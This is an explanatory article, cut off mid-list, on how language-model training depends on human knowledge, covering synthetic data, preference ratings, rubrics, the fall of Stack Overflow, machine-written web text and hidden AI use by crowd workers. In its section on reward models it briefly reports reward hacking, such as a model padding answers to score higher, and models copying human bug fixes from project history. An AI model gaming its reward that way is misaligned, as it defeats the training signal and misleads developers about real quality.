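# Can AI models keep improving as people rely on them? How models depend on human-generated knowledge

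## Where does human knowledge enter an AI model?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its predictions depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set during training. People originally supplied almost everything that training needs, including web pages, books, program code, worked examples, ratings of answers and tests. Developers now have models write much of the training material, and many people ask a model questions they once took to a website, a library or a colleague. Whether models can keep improving under these conditions depends on what people contribute and how much of that could come from other sources.

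Engineers call a training pipeline "human-in-the-loop" when people write, rate, correct or check some of the material. Most leading developers keep the details of their pipelines private, but the chip maker NVIDIA publishes more than most. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) documents the training of a model with 550 billion parameters, and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) documents the training of a smaller model whose recipe the larger one builds on. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released every data point behind still smaller models, with up to 32 billion parameters.

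### Pretraining on text

Training begins with pretraining, in which the network processes a very large body of text and adjusts its parameters to get better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, describes this skill as the source of everything the model knows. But a model that has only been pretrained is not yet a useful assistant. Given a quiz question about one country's capital, it may produce another question about Italy's instead of answering, because quiz questions tend to come in lists.

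NVIDIA pretrained Nemotron 3 Ultra first on 15 trillion tokens chosen for breadth, then on 5 trillion chosen for quality. Web pages and machine-written versions of them made up about 49% of the first phase and 38% of the second. The rest included Wikipedia, academic papers, legal texts, Reddit discussions, mathematics and program code. The people who wrote this material were mostly writing for other people, not to train a model.

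Models can now write some training data, which is called synthetic data. Developers produce it in two ways. In rephrasing, a developer gives a model a human-written document and asks for a new version, perhaps in cleaner prose or as questions and answers. In generation, the developer supplies only a topic or a few keywords and asks for a new text, such as a textbook chapter. Rephrased text still contains the human author's claims, plus any errors the rewriting adds, while generated text can draw only on what the model had already learned.

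Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 small models on natural web text, rephrased text, generated textbooks and mixtures of these. They scored each model on how well it predicted unseen text. With larger amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased and two-thirds natural text reached a given score five to ten times faster than models trained on natural text alone. Training only on rephrased text was no faster than training on natural text, and models trained only on textbooks did notably worse in many subject areas. Generators larger than about 8 billion parameters did not reliably produce better training data, so the small size of the main experiments' generator, which had 7 billion, probably does not explain the textbooks' weak results.

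Rephrasing has become routine. *BeyondWeb* (2025) presents it as an answer to a "data wall", the point at which good web text can no longer keep up with training budgets, and *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) used it to produce a dataset of 486 billion tokens. *It's All Training* (2026), from the French company PleIAs and several universities, goes furthest. Its corpus of almost 80 billion tokens is entirely synthetic, and the models trained on it skip the later stages described below. A 600-million-parameter model trained on a small fraction of the text used for Qwen3-0.6B, a comparable Chinese model, came within 4.7 points of it on multiple-choice tests and within 0.7 points on open-ended ones.

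The "fully synthetic" pipeline still started from human writing, namely 58,698 Wikipedia articles, most of them from a list of subjects that Wikipedia's volunteers consider vital. It generated about a hundred exercises from each passage. The resulting models lagged well behind on tests of broad web knowledge, which the developers attributed to the limited set of sources. Generated text replaced the web's prose and exercises, but the pipeline still relied on Wikipedia's record of facts and on the volunteers' judgment of which facts matter.

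A smaller experiment in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* supports the same conclusion. NVIDIA had one model extract factual statements from Wikipedia and turn them into questions, then added the questions to the final part of another model's pretraining. Accuracy on a test of short factual questions rose from 40.2% to 50.2%. Wikipedia was already in the training mixture, so the gain probably came from better recall of what its editors had written.

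### Demonstrations

In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on sample requests, each with a good response attached, and learns to respond in the same way. As *What Broke & Why* explains, a model that has been through this stage answers a question, where before it would only have continued the text. In principle people write the responses. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* other models wrote most of them, starting from material that people had supplied:

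- For chat, the opening messages came from collections of real users' conversations. A Chinese model, GLM-5, wrote several candidate replies and a judging model picked the best. GLM-5 then played the user for the following turns, using conversation strategies that people had devised, such as challenging an assumption.
- For competitive programming, the problems came from contest websites and an open OpenAI model wrote the solutions, several million of them.
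- For finance, the recipe in *Nemotron 3 Super* began with 565 questions by experts. Software crossed these with large US companies and fiscal years, one model paraphrased the results and drafted answers from the companies' official filings, and another chose among the drafts. The yield was 366,243 question-and-answer pairs, nearly 650 for every question an expert had written.

Models did even more of the work for the customer-service conversations in *Nemotron 3 Super*. They invented the business domains, company policies, software tools and customers, then acted out the conversations and graded them. This produced 279,116 conversations in 838 domains. People only designed the process and did some inspection. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes the NVIDIA software behind several of these datasets. An engineer or an AI agent specifies the data, looks over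 a small preview, revises, and then runs the job at full scale, where programs and model judges filter the results.

Demonstrations written by models still depend on people indirectly, because those models learned from people. If developers train new models on earlier models' output over enough generations, the results can become less accurate and less varied, an effect that researchers call model collapse.

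### Preference ratings and the reward model

For many requests, nobody can write down the one right response, but people can say which of two responses they prefer. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40,476 such comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Three to five people judged each pair of responses on a scale from "much better" to "much worse" and gave a short written reason. Annotators for scientific questions needed a relevant degree, and those for code needed work experience as software engineers. The rules allowed web searches but prohibited language models, though some annotators may not have followed them. The researchers then kept the three ratings that agreed best and dropped any pair on which even those three diverged widely, so the dataset mainly records judgments on which qualified people agree.

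Forty thousand comparisons are far too few to score every answer that a model produces in training. Developers therefore fit a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings. In the classic version it assigns each response a number r, and training adjusts the numbers until

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

matches the recorded choices as closely as possible. Equal scores mean an even chance; the further A's score exceeds B's, the closer the probability comes to one. The number then serves as the reward in reinforcement learning: the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the parameters towards answers that score higher. The whole procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

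A reward model's score only approximates human judgment. A model can therefore raise its reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure, for instance by padding its answers if the reward model gives long ones higher scores. This is called reward hacking. NVIDIA's engineers observed more of it as their models became more capable, especially when the reward model was smaller than the model being trained. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* addresses this with a bigger reward model, built from an early version of Ultra. The training data for Super's reward model had included Wang and colleagues' ratings, visitors' votes from the comparison website LMArena, and newly collected human preferences.

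A model can also replace human annotators, as OpenAI's GPT-4 did for some earlier preference datasets. Wang and colleagues object that GPT-4's accuracy as a judge limits the quality of such data, and that GPT-4 favours its own responses and those of models with similar training. They add that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025 despite having the strongest models. This is indirect evidence, since it shows that the companies expected some benefit but not how large the benefit was.

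### Grading rubrics

A preference records that one answer is better but not why, while a rubric lists the reasons as separate criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual way to turn a rubric into a reward, which is to score the answer on each criterion, multiply each score by that criterion's weight, and add the results.

r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

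A model usually does the scoring, so it matters how much a criterion relies on the scorer's own knowledge. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, contrast "include all relevant clinical facts" with a criterion that asks for guidance on acetaminophen (paracetamol) dosage for a user who weighs 50 kg. The scorer must already know the medicine to apply the first criterion. An expert has supplied some of that knowledge in the second, but has to do so again for every question. Where this is practical, the method works well as a training signal. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), checklists of this kind clearly beat rewards from a single overall rating.

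*RubricBench* (2026) tested models as judges of answers and found that they could apply good criteria but often failed to come up with them. DeepSeek-v3.2 reached 38.8% with a plain prompt and 57.8% with a rubric it had written itself. Rubrics written by human annotators brought a further gain of about 26%, and this gap was stable from small models to the strongest ones tested.

Skalnes and colleagues took answers to 105 health questions that had expert rubrics, and had models write their own rubrics. They then had each answer edited until it satisfied the model's rubric, and counted how many previously missed expert criteria it now met. Rubrics from a small model, Qwen3.8-27B, produced no improvement, while rubrics from Anthropic's Opus-5 produced a small but statistically significant one. The model and expert rubrics agreed much more when answers were made worse. An edit that made an answer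 worse by the model's rubric usually made it worse by the experts' rubric too. On this evidence, from one benchmark and one answering model, generated rubrics can help detect bad answers but are poor targets for improvement.

### Automatic tests

Some work can be checked for correctness, so it doesn't need a judgment of taste. A verifier is anything that does this checking, such as a proof checker, a program's tests, an experiment or an expert. When the verifier is a program, developers can run it millions of times and use its results to train the model, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Nemotron 3 Super* describes how this works for software repair. The model receives a real bug report and an isolated copy of the project, then submits a change to the code. The project's tests then run, and the reward is one if they pass and zero otherwise.

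This is the stage where a model comes closest to learning without a human example, because nobody has to write a solution. People still supplied the bug report, the project and the tests, and in most cases they had already fixed the bug. For Ultra, the engineers had to delete the project's later history and block downloads so that the model could not copy the human fix.

Tests and rewards can also change behaviour without adding knowledge. NVIDIA rewarded a model for abstaining when uncertain, and its score for not making up answers rose from 4.8 after training on demonstrations to 78.7 in the finished model. A model can raise that score by declining more questions, without learning any new facts. There is also no test for much professional work. A report for a client, for example, has to follow unwritten conventions, and its quality depends on what a competent reader would accept.

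### Records of use

After a model is released, its users become another source of human knowledge. Their messages show what people want to know and how they ask for it. Some users also judge the answers, as visitors to LMArena do when they vote for one of two responses. Both kinds of data were used to build the Nemotron models. Simulated users can extend such conversations, but in the chat data a person still wrote the first message. It is less clear how far users' reactions can correct a model's mistakes, since someone who asks a question often cannot tell whether the answer is right.

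These records also become outdated. The WildChat messages that Wang and colleagues sampled stop in April 2024. For Ultra, NVIDIA updated its collection of program code with 173 billion more tokens, but the collection ends on September 30, 2025, about eight months before the company described the model.

### Content, standards and updates

Across these stages, people supply content (what is true), standards (what counts as a good answer), and updates (what has changed since the training material was written). A model can depend on people for each of these separately. All three are cases of epistemic dependence, which means relying on another source for beliefs one cannot establish oneself.

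Suppose a health authority publishes a maximum daily dose of acetaminophen for adults who weigh around 50 kg, after researchers have measured how patients respond and a committee has weighed the results. Hundreds of websites repeat the figure, and a model learns it from them during pretraining. The dose is content, and a rephrasing model can turn one of those pages into a hundred exercises that all give the same dose.

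A physician decides what a good answer must include and writes it into a rubric. For a patient with a low body weight, the answer must state the dose for that weight, and perhaps ask about liver disease first. The dosing guideline contains no such instruction for chatbots. A program could check the arithmetic of a dose per kilogram, but not whether the dose limit is safe or whether the question about liver disease was worth the patient's time.

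If new evidence of liver damage leads the authority to lower the limit, the web will at first hold years of pages with the old figure and a single page with the new one. Rephrasing the old pages would only produce more text with the outdated dose. A rubric that gives the old figure would mark a correct answer as wrong, so the rubric has to be updated along with the content. A model with web search may find the new page at once, and NVIDIA trained Ultra extensively on search tasks. Search shortens the delay before the model's answers reflect the new limit, but the revision itself depends on somebody noticing the harm, measuring it and publishing the result.

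The revised guideline is fresh human data, meaning new text or judgments based on what people found out for themselves, only if the committee went back to the patients and the trials. If its members had asked a model for the safe dose instead, they would probably have received the old figure and published it again. Whether models can keep improving as people rely on them therefore depends on whether content, standards or updates can come from something other than people.

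## Is the public supply of human-written knowledge shrinking?

A model can learn a revised drug dose or the fix for a new software fault only after somebody has written it down where developers can collect it. For pretraining, developers collect text mostly from the public web. People may be posting less there, machine-written pages may be diluting what they do post, and developers may be running out of older text to train on. The evidence is much stronger for some of these developments than for others.

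### Programmers' questions

The steepest documented decline is at Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer each other's technical questions without pay. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reported monthly counts from Stack Overflow's public database. Monthly questions peaked at 207,204 in March 2014, and the yearly total stayed above two million from 2013 to 2017. The yearly total fell to 1,336,266 in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, then to 398,648 in 2024 and 108,981 in 2025. In July 2026 programmers asked 1,442 questions. In September they asked 969, according to KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026).

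The database leaves out deleted questions, and moderators and users have had more time to delete older ones, so the real fall was probably steeper. Counts for single months are less reliable. For June 2026, PPC Land reports 1,076 questions, while KIberblick, using the same database later, reports 1,705. Deletions cannot explain the difference, because they would have lowered the later count. But an error of a few hundred is small compared with a fall of more than 99%. The counts also cover only new questions. About 24 million old questions and 36 million answers remain available to read and train on.

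Programmers had been leaving Stack Overflow for years before ChatGPT. Questions and answers together fell from roughly 110,000 a week in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022. One common explanation is hostile moderation. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, 49% of which were closed, got no response or received negative scores without explanation. If the site had kept losing questions at its average rate between 2016 and 2022, it would have received about 900,000 in 2025, more than eight times the actual number. That is only a linear extrapolation, though, and a shrinking site may lose users at an increasing rate without any new cause.

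Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, tested for a new cause by comparing Stack Overflow with four similar sites. Two were its Russian-language version and a Chinese counterpart, Segmentfault, whose users could not officially get ChatGPT. The other two were mathematics forums, where the early ChatGPT was of little help. The researchers fitted this equation to weekly posts from January 2022 to May 2023:

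log(posts on site p in week t) = α_p + λ_t + β·T + error

Here α_p is the usual level of activity on a site, and λ_t is whatever affected all the sites in a given week, such as a holiday. T is one for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release and zero otherwise, so β measures how much further Stack Overflow fell than the other sites. β isolates ChatGPT's effect only if the sites would otherwise have moved in parallel, as they roughly had in the months before. The extra fall averaged 15% over the first six months and reached about 25% by the end of that period. Some Russian and Chinese programmers got around the restrictions, so the comparison sites probably lost posts to ChatGPT too, which would make the true effect larger than these estimates.

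Years of unfriendly moderation could explain a gradual decline, but they do not easily explain a break in the trend that coincides with ChatGPT's release. However, the study covers only the start of the collapse, and the evidence linking AI tools to the much larger losses since then is mainly that AI use grew over the same period. The share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to the surveys in Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). AI tools are the most likely main cause of these later losses, but there is no comparison group to support that conclusion.

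### Routine and new questions

Losing questions matters less if they only repeated old ones, because a model gains little from another thousand pages on how to write a loop. In a working paper described by Knowledge at Wharton, Neha Sharma and Simin Li looked at 9.3 million Stack Overflow questions from 2018 to 2023. Users tag each question with the tools and languages involved, and the researchers called a question novel if its tags had never appeared together before. After ChatGPT's release, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, or about 10,669 a month, while novel questions rose by 3.9%, or about 1,672 a month. This suggests that programmers took routine problems to ChatGPT but kept asking each other about unfamiliar ones.

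Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, followed the site for longer, to late 2025. They used a model to sort 54,600 questions by difficulty, 30 from each day of the period. Basic questions fell from a third of the total before ChatGPT to about 6.7% three years after its release, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%. Basic questions declined mainly in subjects the site already covered well, which are also the subjects that models handle best.

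These are shares of a total that was falling sharply. Routine questions declined first, but most of the difficult ones later disappeared too. If the same shares held across the whole site, programmers asked about 16,000 advanced questions in November 2022 and about 2,000 in December 2025. The rise in novel questions cannot have lasted either, because the entire site received fewer questions in September 2026 than the monthly increase that Sharma and Li measured.

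Experts withdrew as well as novices, but the evidence on whether they withdrew more is mixed. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found similar declines among novices and experts in the first six months, and no significant change in the votes that posts received. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland tracked 24,304 contributors over 17 months and found that those with high reputations withdrew disproportionately, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026).

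### Wikipedia

Wikipedia also depends on volunteers, but the evidence of decline there is about readers. PPC Land reports that human traffic fell by 8% over a year, while total visits rose because automated crawlers more than made up the difference. An article becomes less valuable as training data if nobody corrects or updates it, not if fewer people read it, so the number of edits is a more relevant measure than traffic.

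*Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (Reeves, Yin and Simperl, 2024) compared twelve Wikipedia language editions, six from countries with access to ChatGPT and six from countries without it. Visits grew in both groups, though generally less where people could use ChatGPT. The study found no significant drop in editing.

An average over a whole encyclopedia could hide losses in the articles that a chatbot replaces most easily. In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025) therefore compared articles with each other. They took 2,206 popular English articles created since January 2020 and asked GPT-3.5, the model behind the early ChatGPT, to write an encyclopedia entry under each title. They counted an article as replaceable if GPT-3.5's version was close to it in meaning. They then compared activity in the year before and the year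 after ChatGPT's release. Among articles up to six months old, monthly views of the replaceable ones fell by about 29,000 relative to the others. Monthly edits fell by about seven relative to the others, but that difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

Activity on the replaceable articles hardly changed, and the gap opened mostly because activity on the other articles increased. ChatGPT may have held back growth that the replaceable articles would otherwise have shared. Alternatively, the less replaceable group may have included many articles about events after September 2021, when GPT-3.5's training data ended, because the model imitated them poorly. People may have become more interested in those events for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. Lyu and colleagues followed the articles only until November 2023 and warn that editors may react more slowly than readers. There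 is good evidence that some readers left Wikipedia, but the evidence that editors left is weak and covers only ChatGPT's first year.

### Machine-written text on the web

Four studies have estimated how much of the wider web AI now writes. Two of them sampled Common Crawl, a public archive that also supplies much of the text for pretraining. These are *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation, and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which used a much larger sample. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled the Internet Archive. The fourth, *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, is a count by the marketing agency Graphite.

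| Source | Text examined | Date | Share written or edited by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age and language with at least 500 characters of main text | August 2026 | 24% (English-only pages: 32.8%) |
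| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published English websites | Mid-2025 | about 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles and lists | Early 2026 | about 50% |

Much of the spread comes from the choice of pages. The share is much higher among new pages than in a full web crawl, which includes pages older than ChatGPT. But only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, and the Pew Research Center cautions that these are not a random selection. News articles and blog posts are more likely to have a date than a restaurant's menu. Graphite narrowed its sample further, to pages marked as articles, and counted an article only if most of its text appeared to involve AI.

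Detectors also make mistakes in both directions. Suppose that a share p of pages is machine-written, that the detector catches a fraction s of those, and that it wrongly flags a fraction e of the human-written ones. The share it flags, f, is then

f = s·p + e·(1 − p), and therefore p = (f − e) / (s − e)

For the Pew sample, f was 10%, and pages from before ChatGPT suggest that e was about 1%. In one benchmark test by Visokay and colleagues, the same detector caught 72% of machine-written English texts. If it did equally well on Pew's pages, the true share would be about 13%.

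That is still far below the 32.8% that Visokay and colleagues estimated for English-only pages. They excluded very short pages and removed menus and other boilerplate before running the detector. It flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, which suggests a more sensitive setting, and their statistical model then subtracted the expected false alarms. They also used a second, different type of detector. These choices probably explain much of the gap, but two careful studies of the same archive still differ by a factor of about three. For other languages, the estimate depends even more on this statistical correction, because the detector caught only 36% of machine-written test texts.

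The studies agree more closely on the direction. All of them show a steep rise after 2022, though Graphite found that the machine-written share of new articles had been flat at around half since early 2025. Its researchers suspect that publishers noticed how poorly such articles do in search results. Visokay and colleagues found that the share among all pages was growing faster, by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025 compared with 4.6 in the two years before. Both findings can be true, because if half of all new pages are machine-written, every crawl moves the total closer to one half, even when the share among new pages has stopped rising. Graphite also sampled only articles, which leaves out shop pages and company sites.

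None of these percentages shows that people are writing less. If people published a hundred pages both last year and this year, while machine-written pages went from zero to a hundred, the machine-written share would rise to 50% with no loss of human writing. The human pages would, however, be harder to find.

A detector also responds to wording and cannot identify where the information came from. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) points out that a person may use AI for an outline, a draft or a final edit. If a nurse notices a side effect on the ward and has a chatbot polish the report, the detector may flag it even though the nurse's observation is new human data. The detector may also pass a page that someone typed by hand using information from a chatbot. The share of machine-written pages is therefore a poor measure of how much new knowledge the web receives.

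Machine-written text is also unevenly spread across the web. Visokay and colleagues ranked websites by how many other well-linked sites link to them. In the most central group, which includes WordPress.org and the European Union's site, 11.6% of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text. In the least central group, which includes dog-walking services and pizza restaurants, the share was 27.5%. For sites ending in .gov and .edu, it was about 6%. The two least central groups accounted for roughly four-fifths of the total increase in machine-written text. A developer who favours the sites of established institutions can avoid much of this text, but loses small sites that may be the only source on a local or specialised subject.

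Dolezal and colleagues examined whether the new text is worse. They measured how close in meaning pairs of websites were, on a scale where identical texts score one. Pairs of machine-written sites averaged 0.070 and pairs of human-written sites averaged 0.053, and websites overall were more similar in months with more AI text. Less varied text is less useful for training, although some of the difference may reflect which subjects people use AI to write about. To check accuracy, the researchers had a model extract factual claims from the sites and paid 50 people to verify them. The rate of false claims did not rise significantly with the amount of AI text, though 75% of the Americans they surveyed believed that errors were becoming more common. This is only weak evidence that accuracy has held up, because each checker handled claims from five articles. The test therefore covered at most 250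 articles over 33 months, too few to detect a modest increase in errors.

### Knowledge that moves into private chats

Stack Overflow's head of community rejects talk of the site's demise, arguing in a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) that critics mistake a change in how people access knowledge for the loss of the knowledge itself. Programmers still solve problems, but many now do so in conversation with a model. *Coding Alone?* traced a similar shift on GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code. Work continued there with less public discussion, and the link between how much individual developers produced and how much they took part in public reviews and comments weakened.

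This shift affects the supply of training data in two ways. First, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note, the company that runs the chatbot owns the conversations, so OpenAI may learn from them while its competitors and the public cannot. Second, a chat often lacks the most useful part, a record of whether the solution worked. On Stack Overflow, people try a posted solution and report the result in votes and comments. A programmer who gets five suggestions from a chatbot and finds that the fourth one works may close the window without telling it. Companies can also pay experts to write down what they know, but this too produces mostly private data.

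### How much text is left

Developers can train on existing text as well as new text, and the research group Epoch AI has estimated how long the existing text will last. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) put the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The figure excludes low-quality text and allows for training on the same text several times.

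They expected, with 80% confidence, that language models would have used all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. If companies choose the model size and amount of text that give the best performance for a given amount of computation, the text lasts until about 2028. But a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. Training on five times as much text would exhaust the stock by 2027, and training on a hundred times as much would have exhausted it by 2025. Nemotron 3 Ultra's 20 trillion tokens, some of them machine-written, equal about a fifteenth of the stock, so NVIDIA at least is not yet close to the limit.

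Epoch AI's earlier forecast, from 2022, predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Villalobos and colleagues revised the date after other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages can train models better than curated collections, and that models can train on the same text several times without much harm. The new estimate could be wrong for similar reasons, but researchers still rely on it. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) cites it as a reason to produce synthetic data.

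If developers used up the stock of text, they could still train every later model on it, but they could no longer improve models simply by adding more of the same. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that developers could still improve models for a while by making them larger, without adding text, and they expect techniques such as synthetic data to succeed after that.

New writing makes almost no difference to these dates. In Semafor's 2024 article *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast*, Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, said that data on the internet was growing by about 7% a year and training datasets by 200%. A developer who starts with 20 trillion tokens and triples that every year would reach a fixed stock of 300 trillion in about two and a half years. If the stock grows by 7% a year, it would take about two months longer.

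The number of tokens in a source is also a poor guide to what models would lose without it. At a few hundred tokens each, Stack Overflow's 60 million questions and answers come to roughly 20 billion tokens, less than a ten-thousandth of the stock. Yet Han and colleagues point out that developers of early open models chose to include text from Stack Overflow's network, and that OpenAI made a deal for the site's content in 2024. Even hundreds of trillions of unused tokens might not include a description of a bug that programmers first encountered last month.

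## Are paid annotators and experts still an independent source?

Developers pay people for ratings, demonstrations and rubrics because these should contain information that the model lacks and the public web does not supply. If a doctor marks an answer as dangerous after the model rated it highly, training on the doctor's judgment can correct the model. But if the doctor pastes the answer into a chatbot and submits its response, the developer pays an expert's fee for the chatbot's judgment and records it as human.

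### Hidden AI use among crowd workers

Crowd workers, who do small online tasks for a fee, have labelled much of the data used in machine learning. For *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid 44 of them on the marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk to shorten abstracts of medical papers to about 100 words. The researchers then trained a classifier on older summaries by people and on ChatGPT's summaries of the same abstracts. The classifier marked 21 of the 46 new summaries as machine-written, or 15 with a stricter threshold, for an estimated share of 33% to 46%.

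Recordings of the workers' keystrokes supported the result. With the stricter threshold, the classifier marked none of the five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything as AI-generated. It marked ten of the 13 that contained pasted text but shared little wording with the abstract. The sample was only 46 summaries, however, so the uncertainty range for the estimate is wide, from about 20% to 61%.

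Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues ran a larger follow-up on Prolific, a marketplace aimed at researchers. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) estimated that about 30% of workers used a model. The estimate was 27.6% without restrictions and 15.8% when the researchers both told workers not to use AI and disabled copying and pasting. Of 31 workers who left near-certain traces of model use, such as text from ChatGPT's web page, only 11 admitted it.

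These figures date from mid-2023 and concern a task unusually easy to delegate to a chatbot. Xu and Malkin (2026) collected newer data for *A Penny for Your Prompts* in July and August 2025, using a short survey about drones and privacy. They suspected AI use if a participant copied the survey's text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted something for every open question, or admitted using AI. On Prolific, 8% of participants met at least one of these criteria, compared with 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may not have been separate people.

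Attempts to prevent AI use made less difference than the choice of marketplace. When Xu and Malkin asked Prolific participants not to use AI, suspected cases fell from four in fifty to none, a drop that could be due to chance. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copying and pasting, but at least 27.5% of participants still appeared to use a model, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy.

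In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed AI use. This doesn't measure how many workers used AI, and many cases probably went unseen. Among researchers with more than five years' experience, 60% had noticed it. Unusually fast work was one of the two most common warning signs, but Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users took longer than the others, with a median of ten minutes against six. That difference was not statistically significant, but it suggests that screening for speed will miss many AI users.

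There is only anecdotal evidence about whether the experts whom AI developers now hire use AI to do their work. According to Futurism, a spokeswoman for Mercor, which recruits such experts, told the Wall Street Journal that some contractors had used AI to rate AI output. Expert work pays better than a five-minute survey and often comes with time-tracking software, so the figures for crowd workers may be a poor guide to how common AI use is among experts.

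### Why copied answers matter even when they are good

The machine-written summaries in the Prolific study kept more of the keywords that carried essential information than the human summaries did (40.1% against 31.2%), but they were also much more alike, scoring 45.6% on a measure of similarity against 27.1% for the human ones. In the drone survey, suspected AI answers were longer and covered more themes, but only 11.1% asked for the operator to delete the recorded data, compared with 29.6% of the other answers. A company that relied on the suspected AI answers would have underestimated how many people wanted deletion.

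Similar answers also weaken the main defence against individual mistakes, which is to ask several people and average. Suppose n raters score the same response. Each score contains a random error with variance σ², and the errors of any two raters have correlation r. The variance of the average error is then

σ²/n × (1 + (n − 1)r)

With independent raters it would be σ²/n. The correlated group is therefore only as reliable as a smaller number of independent raters, namely

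n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten raters whose errors correlate at 0.3 count as about 2.7 independent raters (10/3.7). A hundred count as about 3.3, and adding more can never bring the count above 1/r, where r is the correlation between their errors. Two raters who agree because both are right do not raise r.

Copying can raise r quickly. Suppose three of ten raters paste in the same model's answer, the other seven work independently, and everyone is equally accurate. The three copies share a single error, so the group counts as 6.25 independent raters. If eight copy, it counts as about 1.5. A more accurate model would make the average rating more accurate, but hiring more people would not remove the model's remaining errors. If the copied model is the one being trained, or a closely related one, those are the errors the ratings should have corrected.

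Quality control can make this worse. Wang and colleagues kept only the three ratings that agreed best, which is sensible when disagreement comes from carelessness. But if three of five raters had pasted in the same chatbot's verdict, this method would have kept those three ratings and discarded the two independent ones.

### Open assistance

Some developers and researchers openly use AI suggestions and have a person check each one. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 annotators. In the main experiment, annotators read 200 excerpts from community conversations about COVID-19 in New York and chose which themes applied, such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people judged each excerpt. One group saw no suggestions, a second saw a list of themes suggested by GPT-4, a third saw the same list labelled as AI-generated, and a fourth saw the suggestions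 already highlighted on the form.

Annotators with suggestions were no faster, but they felt more confident. Their choices also moved much closer to the model's. Without suggestions, a majority of the five annotators chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had proposed, compared with 81% to 87% with suggestions. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. Complete agreement among the five rose from 8% without suggestions to 38% with highlighted suggestions.

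Schroeder and colleagues then used the annotators' majority labels as the answer key for grading GPT-4, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly added themes. The same GPT-4 answers scored 0.47 against the key from unassisted annotators and 0.79 against the key from assisted ones. A developer who switched from the first key to the second would see a large rise in the score without any improvement in the model.

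The suggestions may have improved the labels. Unassisted annotators found four excerpts in which people based their vaccine decision on data, while those who saw GPT-4's list found 19. The unassisted annotators may have missed 15 cases, or GPT-4 may apply a broader idea of what counts as data. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right, because the themes are matters of interpretation and have no independent answer key. Annotators were more confident with help but failed simple comprehension questions just as often. They were crowd workers, and experts might reject wrong suggestions more often.

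Other forms of help leave more of the judgment to people. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Ashktorab and colleagues in which AI support let annotators apply one label to many records at once, and both speed and accuracy improved. The order of work probably matters too. When Velutharambath and colleagues analysed their survey's free-text answers, two of them first listed the themes independently. A model run separately on the same answers added two themes to their 26. Because the researchers had recorded their own judgments first, they could see what the model contributed.

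### Paying for information without an answer key

A developer who buys subjective ratings has no correct answers to check them against. Peer prediction is a family of scoring rules for this situation, which reward a worker for answers that are informative about other workers' answers. Rewarding simple agreement would fail, because workers who all paste from the same chatbot agree perfectly. Zhang and colleagues therefore give credit only for agreement that a model's answer cannot explain. For a task such as labelling online comments as toxic or harmless, the procedure works as follows:

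1. The developer gives each comment to several workers and also has a language model label it.
2. The developer sorts the comments into two piles according to the model's label and makes all further comparisons within a pile.
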